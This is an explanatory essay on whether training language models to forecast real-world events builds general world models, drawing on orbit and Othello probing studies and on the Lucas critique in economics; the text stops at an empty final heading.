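# Whether learning to predict real-world events builds general world models

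## The two claims and what would tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining, and then usually train it further on narrower tasks. Since 2025, several research groups have used that later stage to teach models to forecast events. The model gives probabilities for events such as elections, price moves, wars or product launches, and its reward depends on what actually happens.

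Researchers disagree about what this extra training does to a model. Some expect it to produce better world models. A world model is an internal representation of how things in the world are and how they affect one another, good enough to answer questions the model wasn't trained on. A causal model is a world model that also correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed something from outside. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but only a causal model would also capture the fact that pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

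In its strongest form, the forecasting claim is that enough training on a wide enough range of forecasting questions should force a model to represent the underlying causes of events, and that those representations should also help with planning, research and advice. Supporters reason that questions about elections, interest rates and chip factories have little in common on the surface, so no single trick will keep earning reward across all of them.

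The pretraining claim is that a model has already built a general world model by the time forecasting training starts, because predicting text about the world well requires modelling the world. On this view, forecasting training mainly improves calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the use of documents given to the model. Both claims could be partly true, so the dispute is about how much of a trained forecaster's gain comes from a better world model and how much comes from better calibration and use of documents.

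### How a language model becomes a forecaster

In pretraining, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any kind of document, and most of its information about politics or chemistry comes from this stage.

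Forecasting fine-tuning starts from that model and applies reinforcement learning on outcomes. Trainers pose a question whose outcome they know but the model's training data does not include. The model writes several separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A formula scores each attempt against the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The basic method does not score the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound analysis that reaches the same probability.

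Training this way would be too slow if trainers had to wait months for each event. They avoid the wait by using questions whose answers became known after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for doing this on a much larger scale in their position paper, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They give the example of a model whose knowledge ends on 30 November 2023. If it is asked, as of 12 December 2023, whether SpaceX will bring a spacecraft back from orbit by June 2024, it has to make a forecast, even though the answer has been known since 14 March 2024. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe the passage of time as free supervision because events label the questions without the need for an annotator.

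A model with an old cutoff lacks recent news, so most forecasting systems add retrieval. They search a news archive for articles from before the question's date, rank them, and give the model the best passages before it answers. Retrieval can leak the answer, because publishers update web pages after the printed date and a single article from the wrong week may contain it. Lee and colleagues list such leaks among the flaws in early reports, mostly from 2024, that language models forecast nearly as well as the best humans. Some of those reports also used questions that had resolved before the model's cutoff, or samples too small to support any conclusion.

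### Why forecasting might teach something new

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, states the premise of the forecasting claim most sharply. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubts that language models have world models at all. A world model would make it possible to predict what will happen, he says, but a language model can only "predict what a person would say". People have models of the world, but in his view a language model doesn't acquire one by copying what they say.

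Sutton also argues that anyone who builds a model of the world makes predictions and can check them against what happens. He says a language model in conversation makes no predictions of that kind, and an unexpected reply changes nothing in the model. Patel objected that next-token prediction does exactly this, since the model guesses what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is something the model ought to say, which makes it an action rather than an observation of how the world responds.

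Forecasting fine-tuning seems to address this complaint, because the model predicts a probability and training updates its weights based on what happens. But some of Sutton's other views count against this approach. When Patel asked whether a pretrained model might be a good starting point for learning from experience, Sutton said no. He said that methods that begin from human knowledge have in practice always lost to methods that learn from experience alone. He also divides knowledge into two parts, what will happen after an action and which events follow which other events. A model that forecasts the news practices the second but not the first, because it never acts, and a causal model matters most for predicting the consequences of actions.

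The people who do train forecasters are more cautious. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a model called OpenForecaster using questions that other language models had written from news articles. They argue at the end that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and make the best possible updates to its world model. They add that larger-scale training of whole forecasting systems "may lead to emergent improvements in such capabilities". This is a hope about scale, while their experiments measure the accuracy, calibration and consistency of the model's answers.

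Lee and colleagues go further and propose mixing forecasting questions into the general training of language models. They want predictive skill to become part of how a model reasons about anything uncertain, such as a company's plan for adopting a new technology or an automated scientist's choice of which experiment to run first.

Reinforcement learning has so far had its great successes in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Most judgements people want, such as those about a merger or a package of sanctions, can be checked only against what happens later. Forecasting is attractive partly because it uses later events to check answers on any subject where somebody can write a question with a clear resolution.

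Work on agents, meaning models that act in websites, games and other software, gives the forecasting claim some indirect support. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) accepts that ordinary text may give a model implicit knowledge of the world, and adds that further training on records of actions and their results can improve its predictions of consequences. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that predicting future observations can improve an agent's reasoning and decisions. These results may not carry over to forecasting the news, though, because an agent can repeat an action on a website many times and see each result, while a forecaster only observes events, many of which happen once, such as a parliament confirming a particular prime minister.

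### Why pretraining may have done the work already

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the pretraining claim in a 2023 interview with Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. The statistics of human writing result from what people think, feel and do. Sutskever argued that a network that compresses those statistics well enough has to learn what in the world generates them.

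*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that text can be much harder to predict than it was to write. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor each number. Prediction can therefore reward abilities that no human has. The training text also includes the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day, which perhaps no human could have foreseen. If this argument is right, pretraining already includes event forecasting, on a scale that no writer of forecasting questions will match.

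But this argument is about what very good prediction would require, not what a finite network learns on the way there. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT will obviously not factor large numbers. Most tokens in a news report follow from grammar, house style or the headline above them. The few that report something unexpected account for a small part of the error that training reduces, so a network could lower its total error a great deal while learning little about why governments fall.

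Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by asking whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict human text correctly or is contained in the human reasoning it reproduces. The training objective alone does not settle this. Asked about an election, a model might work out how the vote will go, because the text to come depends on it. Or it might reproduce a commentator's likely reasoning about the vote and accept whatever answer that reasoning produces. Either method could forecast well, but in the second case the model of politics is the commentator's, which is close to what Sutton suspects.

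In a later piece, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) argues that language models clearly represent the world in depth because their training gives them an incentive to. He thinks people who refuse to call the result a world model are defining the term by the process they believe is necessary to build one, when they should look at what the system can do. He cares more about whether pretraining gives reinforcement learning something to build on, and he takes models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as proof that it does.

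He also points out that the outcome of each attempt provides on the order of one bit of information, though an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. This makes the forecasting claim less plausible, because a few thousand yes-or-no outcomes could easily teach a model to be less confident, but it is harder to see how they could teach it economics. It may still be possible, since rewards that carry similarly little information took pretrained models to olympiad level in mathematics.

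A model almost never reaches the right answer to a hard mathematical problem without sound intermediate steps, but it can predict an event correctly without them. Lee and colleagues count this difference as an obstacle to their own programme. If the event happened, a model that said 100% gets the full reward whatever its reasons were. Because each question resolves only once, repeated training on the same questions pushes the model's probabilities towards 0% and 100%, after which the reward does little to favour better searching or reasoning.

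A narrower doubt is whether the skill transfers to other fields. Practice on news questions may teach a model calibration on news questions without making it any better at judging whether its own code or research is correct. The usual reply is to widen the questions to include how a patient's illness will progress, whether a clinical trial will finish, or which tests will fail after a programmer changes a piece of software. That may well work, but if a model needs questions from each field to improve in that field, it is learning the fields one by one, and its improvement is not yet evidence of a general world model.

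The answer matters to AI safety researchers because some of them want AI that improves society's judgement, for example by warning governments what a policy will probably do or telling a laboratory how likely a safety plan is to fail. A system that only returns probabilities looks less dangerous than one that acts. If the pretraining claim is right, building such a system mostly teaches a model to state its confidence better, using abilities it already has. If the forecasting claim is right, anyone who funds this work for the sake of better judgement also speeds up general capability, because a richer model of politics, markets and technology is as useful for planning and running research as it is for giving advice.

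### Sorting events and stating confidence

Most studies of forecasting report a Brier score, which mixes the two things in dispute. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

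Averaged over many questions, the Brier score splits into three parts. Forecasters call this the Murphy decomposition, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If 30% of the events come true, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.21. Discrimination, which Murphy called "resolution", measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from events that will not. Suppose a forecaster divides the questions into two equal groups, and 60% of the events in the first group come true and none in the second. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gives for a group and how often events in that group occur. It is zero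 if the forecaster says 60% for the first group and 0% for the second, but (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05 if the forecaster says 90% and 10%.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% and 0% on the two groups | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 90% and 10% on the same two groups | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

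Moving from 0.17 to 0.12 cuts the score by 29% without sorting the events any better. A clerk with a list of past outcomes could do it without reading the questions, by replacing every 90% with 60% and every 10% with 0%. If the forecaster can also split the 60% group into halves where 90% and 30% of the events come true, and reports those rates as its probabilities, the score falls to 0.075. The clerk couldn't make that split, because it requires information about the events themselves.

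The sizes are realistic, since Turtel and colleagues report that their training improved the Brier score of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error. A gain that large could in principle come from the clerk's method alone, and the fall in calibration error suggests that some of it did.

### Evidence that could separate the claims

The most direct test is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training set. The forecasting claim predicts transfer even to tasks quite unlike the training questions. For example, a model that learned how economies work from questions on interest rates should also get better at analysing an unfamiliar currency crisis. Better calibration alone is weaker evidence, because it can transfer without better answers. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science, which is consistent with the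 pretraining claim. More accurate answers on those tests would be harder to reconcile with it.

Another test separates discrimination from calibration. Researchers can adjust the untrained model's probabilities with a correction fitted to old questions, then see how much of the trained model's lead remains. They can also compare only how the models rank events, by measuring how often an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not. Stretching or shrinking all the probabilities together does not change this ranking. If the lead disappears under these checks, training taught the model to express information it already had as better-calibrated probabilities.

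A lead in discrimination might still come from better reading, since a model that finds the relevant sentence in five news articles will also be better at separating events that happen from those that don't. It therefore helps to compare accuracy without the articles, where any remaining advantage must come from the weights. That advantage still need not be a world model. Training could have taught the model a few sound habits, such as expecting things to stay as they are until the deadline passes. The training questions also contain news, so a model trained on thousands of them may simply have more recent information.

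Researchers can also look inside the network, usually with a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some quantity off the network's internal activity. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* cites it as evidence that representations of a world can emerge from such data. If forecasting training builds world models, representations of this sort should appear or sharpen during the training. If it mostly adjusts confidence, they should stay roughly the same, with the changes concentrated near the point where the model produces its forecast. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not be using the information the probe finds. To test whether it is, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the forecasts change.

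The hardest test for a forecaster is to change the conditions. Regularities that hold in one period can fail in the next, and Lee and colleagues warn that a model that learns economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a downturn. A causal model should still predict well after such a change, or at least get the direction of the effect right, and it should be able to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. News questions seldom test this because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise, such as how an election would have gone with a different candidate. The test needs a setting where someone can run the experiment or already knows the rule that produces the data, and physics has many such settings.

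## A model that predicts planetary orbits without learning gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions accurately, but they didn't explain the ellipses and were no use for other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his law for the force between two masses, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *G* is a constant. The same law covers tides and falling stones.

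A forecaster can predict the path of a single planet around a star by extending its past ellipse or by calculating the gravitational force. Both methods give the same positions if nothing disturbs the orbit, so accurate predictions of ordinary orbits can't show which one the forecaster is using. The predictions would differ if the star suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape, but extending its old path would predict that it kept circling. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict orbits, then tested whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics.

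### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine how to treat every new case, so any learner has to rely on its own tendencies, called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a certain world model should treat new cases according to that model. Their test, the inductive bias probe, starts with a world model that the researchers propose, written as a rule that assigns every input to a state.

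Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at the left end and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at the second position, so they lead to the same state. A network first learns to predict the next move from many such sequences. The probe then has four steps:

1. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, and build a small dataset that pairs sequences with the labels of the positions where they end.
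2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and collect its predictions for other sequences.
3. They repeat this for 100 datasets, each time starting from the original network.
4. They compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

A network that has learned the positions should give matching predictions for two sequences that end in the same place. It should also give different predictions fairly often for sequences that end in different places, which rules out a network that answers 0 to everything. If *m*(*x*) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for sequence *x*, the two scores are:

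Same-state score = probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*), when *x* and *y* lead to the same state

Different-state score = 1 − probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*), when *x* and *y* lead to different states

Vafa and colleagues scale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. On the five-position line, the transformer (the type of network behind most language models) always ranked a legal move first. But its same-state score was only 0.48, meaning it didn't reliably treat two routes to the same position as equivalent.

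In the orbit experiment, the state is a list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so two inputs almost never match exactly. The probe therefore checks whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions. It compares the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens, which produced 20 billion tokens in total. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token from these positions, without any data on masses or forces.

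The model's predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is, and still about a thousand times smaller 100 steps ahead.

In the probe, however, the network was fine-tuned on small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the Newtonian state, and it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

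They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples:

| Sample | Recovered formula for the force (true law: *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
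| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Only two of the five formulas contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it. But I would not draw strong conclusions from the particular formulas.

The search could combine sines, cosines and exponentials, so it will return a different odd formula each time if the errors have no pattern. The formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contains five other laws.

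Making the task easier did not help much. Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and gave it two answers from each orbit before it predicted the rest, so that it could infer constants such as the masses. The recovered law was *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which weakens with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong.

General language models also did badly on a smaller version of the task. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not mention gravity. In the July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, symbolic regression recovered a force proportional to *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini and to 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude, so none of the three laws included distance.

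This was a small test with five solar systems, and in some of them the force barely changed along the orbit, so a formula without distance could fit fairly well. The models are also well over a year old. Any of them could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to apply it to a column of unlabelled numbers. A forecasting model could similarly fail to apply economics from its training data.

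### Was the force there before fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is used to examine. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that this explains the orbit result. They repeated the experiment but froze the network's weights after training, then looked for a fixed weighted sum of its internal activity that would give the force.

On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same method applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the correlation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Speed and distance had become harder to read from the network's deeper layers, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

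They also found that fine-tuning can make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of supernovae, none of their networks predicted the explosion well, and a readout from the frozen activity correlated at only about 0.2 with the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict internal energy during the fine-tuning itself.

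This is a serious objection to the solar system test, but it doesn't overturn the whole result. Vafa and colleagues' larger force experiment used thousands of systems with stars of many different masses, and it didn't find Newton's law either. A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't show that the network computes orbits from forces. A planet's acceleration is the change in its velocity from one moment to the next, so any model that predicts positions precisely will contain information closely related to force.

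*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for part of the failure, which is that the network starts with no information about which of the 7,000 bins are neighbours. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of a bin's location from the original network explained only 86% of the variation. With locations this imprecise, a network would struggle to calculate distances, let alone their squares.

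Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variation in the parameters of the ellipse but only about 90% of the variation in force. With two positions, it explained 99.9% of the variation in force but about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's parameters. They call the long-memory network Keplerian and the short-memory network Newtonian.

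On this scale, Internò and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 is about 83%, which is lower than Liu and colleagues found in a network they class as Keplerian. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that a network can be fitting curves even when the force can be read from it. Liu and colleagues used a simpler task than the original, with one planet at a time and a star whose mass never changed, so their Newtonian network could not learn how force depends on the star's mass.

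The Keplerian network also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured this network, even though it represented force less exactly. Researchers got the network that represented force more exactly by limiting its memory to two positions, and they chose that limit because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

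### The same disagreement over Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the original Othello-GPT on lists of moves alone, then built probes that read the whole board from the network's activity. When they altered the activity so that the probes read a slightly different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

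Their probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may compute the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Later work largely resolves this concern. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

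Vafa and colleagues ran their own probe on Othello and got a less favorable result. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But its different-state score was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for a transformer with no Othello training, which means that learning the game had made the trained model more likely to treat different boards as the same.

The boards it grouped together often allowed the same next moves. The score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board. The networks often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one, so the networks had recovered enough of the board for the task they were trained on.

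These findings are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues showed that the network's activity contains information about the board and that this information affects the predicted moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new from 100 examples. The activity also contains a lot of other information, and fine-tuning can use any of it. Altering the activity and checking for legal moves also can't show whether the network would distinguish two boards for some other purpose.

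A network can contain information without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the state of an Othello board from a one-layer network, but altering that information did not change the network's moves in the expected way, as it did in a four-layer network.

Vafa and colleagues also found a benefit from pretraining. When they fine-tuned transformers to predict which colour had more discs, the one pretrained on Othello moves reached 96% accuracy and the one without pretraining reached 75%. The pretrained network's knowledge of the board was incomplete, but it transferred to a question that pretraining had not covered.

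### From orbits to news

All these experiments used games or simulated physics, so applying them to event forecasting requires an argument. Equal predictions can come from different mechanisms, and this is the point that carries over most easily. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. One reasoned from inflation and employment, and the other copied the probability implied by bond prices. They get the same Brier score, and so the same reward, whatever the bank does.

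It takes many outcomes to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate, even when their forecasts differ. If events have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question. That difference varies by chance by about 0.09 between questions, so it takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. The orbit result also supports Patel's point that each outcome can teach only a little. An orbit token can carry almost 13 bits of information, compared with at most one for a yes-or-no outcome, yet the network did not learn gravity from 20 billion of them.

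The Othello result suggests that a model trained to predict events might not learn the differences between situations that lead to the same outcome. For example, one government may survive the year because it is popular, and another because its opponents can't agree on a replacement. A forecaster asked whether each will still be in office in December can treat them alike, because the answer is the same. An adviser would need to distinguish them, because a pact between the opposition parties would threaten only the second government. The difference would also matter to a forecaster if conditions changed, as they do when a government adopts a new economic policy.

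But supporters of the forecasting claim expect shortcuts to fail on news because it is far more varied than orbits. The orbit network only had to predict orbits, and continuing a curve always worked well enough. A forecaster may also face questions about the government's poll ratings and the opposition's negotiations, and answering those would require telling the two cases apart. Likewise, training an Othello network to count discs as well as predict moves would encourage it to distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

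There is some evidence that varied training leads to shared representations. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. The networks used a shared internal board for both games. A probe trained on one game could be used to alter the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probe. However, the networks saw 20 million games of each type, and they predicted moves slightly less well than networks trained on a single game. Sharing a board between two familiar games also falls well short of handling an unfamiliar one.

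Training on varied subjects doesn't remove every shortcut, either. Predicting no change before the deadline works for wars, mergers and product launches, and so does relying on a market price quoted in an article. Adding more subjects would reward these shortcuts more often, unless the questions included enough cases where they fail.

Forecasting models also start from a pretrained language model, whereas the orbit network started from random weights and was trained only on coordinates. Fine-tuning for forecasting may only need to reward reasoning that uses mechanisms already described in the pretraining data, which is close to the pretraining claim.

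Fine-tuning could also do harm, if Internò and colleagues are right that training on narrow data can erase what a network has learned. Their method added a new output layer and trained the whole network to predict forces, whereas a forecaster still outputs text, so the damage may well be smaller. This risk is still a reason to test a trained forecaster on subjects its training questions didn't cover, where it could have got worse or better.

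## Economic models that forecast well until policy changed

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether a model that forecasts well can also predict the effects of a new policy. At the time, governments and central banks relied on large econometric models, systems of equations whose coefficients economists had estimated from past data on wages, prices, spending and interest rates. The models forecast the next few quarters well, so economists also used them to compare policies. They changed a tax rate or the growth of the money supply in the equations, kept the coefficients the same, and calculated what would happen.

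In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that using such models to compare policies was worthless, however accurate their forecasts. The coefficients describe how people behaved under past policies, and people who expect a different policy will behave differently. The relations that an economic model has learned can therefore change when policy changes, whereas the planets in the orbit experiment always followed the same law.

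### The Phillips curve

In 1958 Bill Phillips published a study of Britain from 1861 to 1957, which found that wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists extended this relation, the Phillips curve, to prices. The large forecasting models included a version of it and implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

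Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected in the late 1960s that inflation raises employment only while it surprises people. Once workers expect prices to rise by 6% a year, they ask for matching raises, and firms no longer gain by hiring more. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in many rich countries. Lucas pointed out that the fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

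The episode made the critique famous, but it did not isolate the effect of changing expectations. Oil prices also jumped in 1973, and some Keynesian economists attributed most of what happened to other causes.

A small example isolates the effect of expectations. Suppose output rises by 0.5% for each percentage point of inflation above what people expect:

Output gain = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

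For years, people expect 2% and actual inflation varies around that. An economist with no data on expectations regresses output on inflation and finds:

Output gain = 0.5 × inflation − 1

This equation forecasts perfectly. The −1 comes from the 2% inflation that people expect, but the economist can't discover that from the data because expectations have never changed. The government then announces a 6% inflation target. The regression predicts a gain of 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. But people believe the announcement and expect 6%, so the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0.

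| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Predicted output gain | Actual output gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6% | 5% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 6% | 6% | 2 | 0 |
| 6% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

After the announcement, every prediction is too high by exactly 2. A forecaster who notices this can subtract 2 and be accurate again without knowing why. Lucas observed that professional forecasters did much the same when a model's errors ran in one direction for several quarters, adjusting the constant in the equation by the average error. They also re-estimated their equations often and ignored data from before 1947, which would make little sense if the relations were fixed. Some of their accuracy therefore came from following shifts after they had happened, which doesn't help a government decide whether to announce 6%. A language model that reads recent news articles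 before answering may get a similar correction.

In Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve, policy can change the slope as well as the constant. A seller whose price goes up can't tell at first whether demand for the product has risen or whether all prices are rising. If general inflation is usually steady, the seller takes the higher price as a sign of demand and produces more. If inflation is erratic, the seller largely ignores it. The slope is:

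β × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *τ*² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, *σ*² is the variance of that level around what people expected, and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is real. If β is 1 and the variances are equal, the slope is 0.5, as in the example. If a new policy triples *σ*², the slope falls to 0.25, and subtracting a constant no longer corrects the forecast.

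The errors can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms expected it to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. Firms would hurry to invest before it ended, and he calculated that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

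### Forecasting without economic theory

Christopher Sims agreed that the large models rested on assumptions nobody should believe, but he did not conclude that they were useless for policy. *Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims, 1980) proposed estimating models with far fewer theoretical restrictions. The standard version, now called a vector autoregression, predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables and uses little economic theory beyond the choice of which variables to include.

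Sims used the example of a sales tax on a single product. If the product has never been taxed, an economist has to estimate supply and demand separately to predict what a tax would do. If the tax has gone up and down before, for reasons unrelated to the market, a simple regression on past tax changes will predict the effect of the next one. Sims thought most practical policymaking was like the second case, with officials choosing their next step under a rule the public already understood. He conceded that choosing between rules requires a model of how people form expectations.

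Christopher Sims, a leading advocate of statistical forecasting, argued in *Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?* (1986) that they are. But he didn't think a forecasting record was enough by itself, because any model used for decisions also needs some assumptions about causes. He recommended vector autoregressions partly because they allow economists to measure the uncertainty in those assumptions.

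A model may still forecast well after a small policy change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relays an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that the public would take a long time to notice a modest change. In the example above, if the government quietly raised inflation from 2% to 2.2%, the regression would predict a gain of 0.1, and it would be right as long as people still expected 2%. Whether a change is small enough depends on how people perceive it. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) makes this the central issue and concludes that economists can't apply past responses to a new regime without a further assumption.

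Other economists responded to Lucas by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead and revise their plans when policy changes. If causal structure helped with ordinary forecasting, these models should have clearly beaten the statistical ones. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) compared forecasts from a leading DSGE model with those from a vector autoregression and from the Federal Reserve's staff. They gave each model only the data available when the staff made their forecasts.

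The DSGE model's errors were similar to the others' and often smaller, but all three methods did very badly. From 1992 to 2006 they could predict growth and inflation somewhat for the current quarter and almost not at all for later quarters. Edge and Gürkaynak explain that a central bank that controls inflation well removes the movements a forecaster could have predicted. A good thermostat does the same to the temperature of a house. The little variation that remains is mostly random, so an engineer who understands the boiler can't forecast it any better than someone who doesn't, although the engineer would still be far better at predicting what happens if someone turns the boiler off.

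In later comparisons, no type of model consistently forecast best. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-Of-Sample than VAR Models?*, found that simple autoregressions, which predict a variable from its own past, were typically best for output growth at short horizons, and DSGE models at long ones. For inflation the ranking was reversed, and the rankings changed over time. Minford, Xu and Zhou, in *How Good Are Out of Sample Forecasting Tests on DSGE Models*, used simulated economies, where they knew the true model, and found that a badly wrong DSGE model could still forecast better than a vector autoregression.

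Newer machine learning methods have not resolved this question either. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) reports a 2024 finding that transformers adapted to economic time series did no better than established linear models. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025), a transformer with only about 50,000 parameters, trained heavily on simulations from a DSGE model, gave better probability forecasts than a vector autoregression for five of seven variables. This suggests that theory can help when data are scarce, but ordinary forecasts don't test whether the network would correctly predict the effects of a new policy.

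### Learning from many changes

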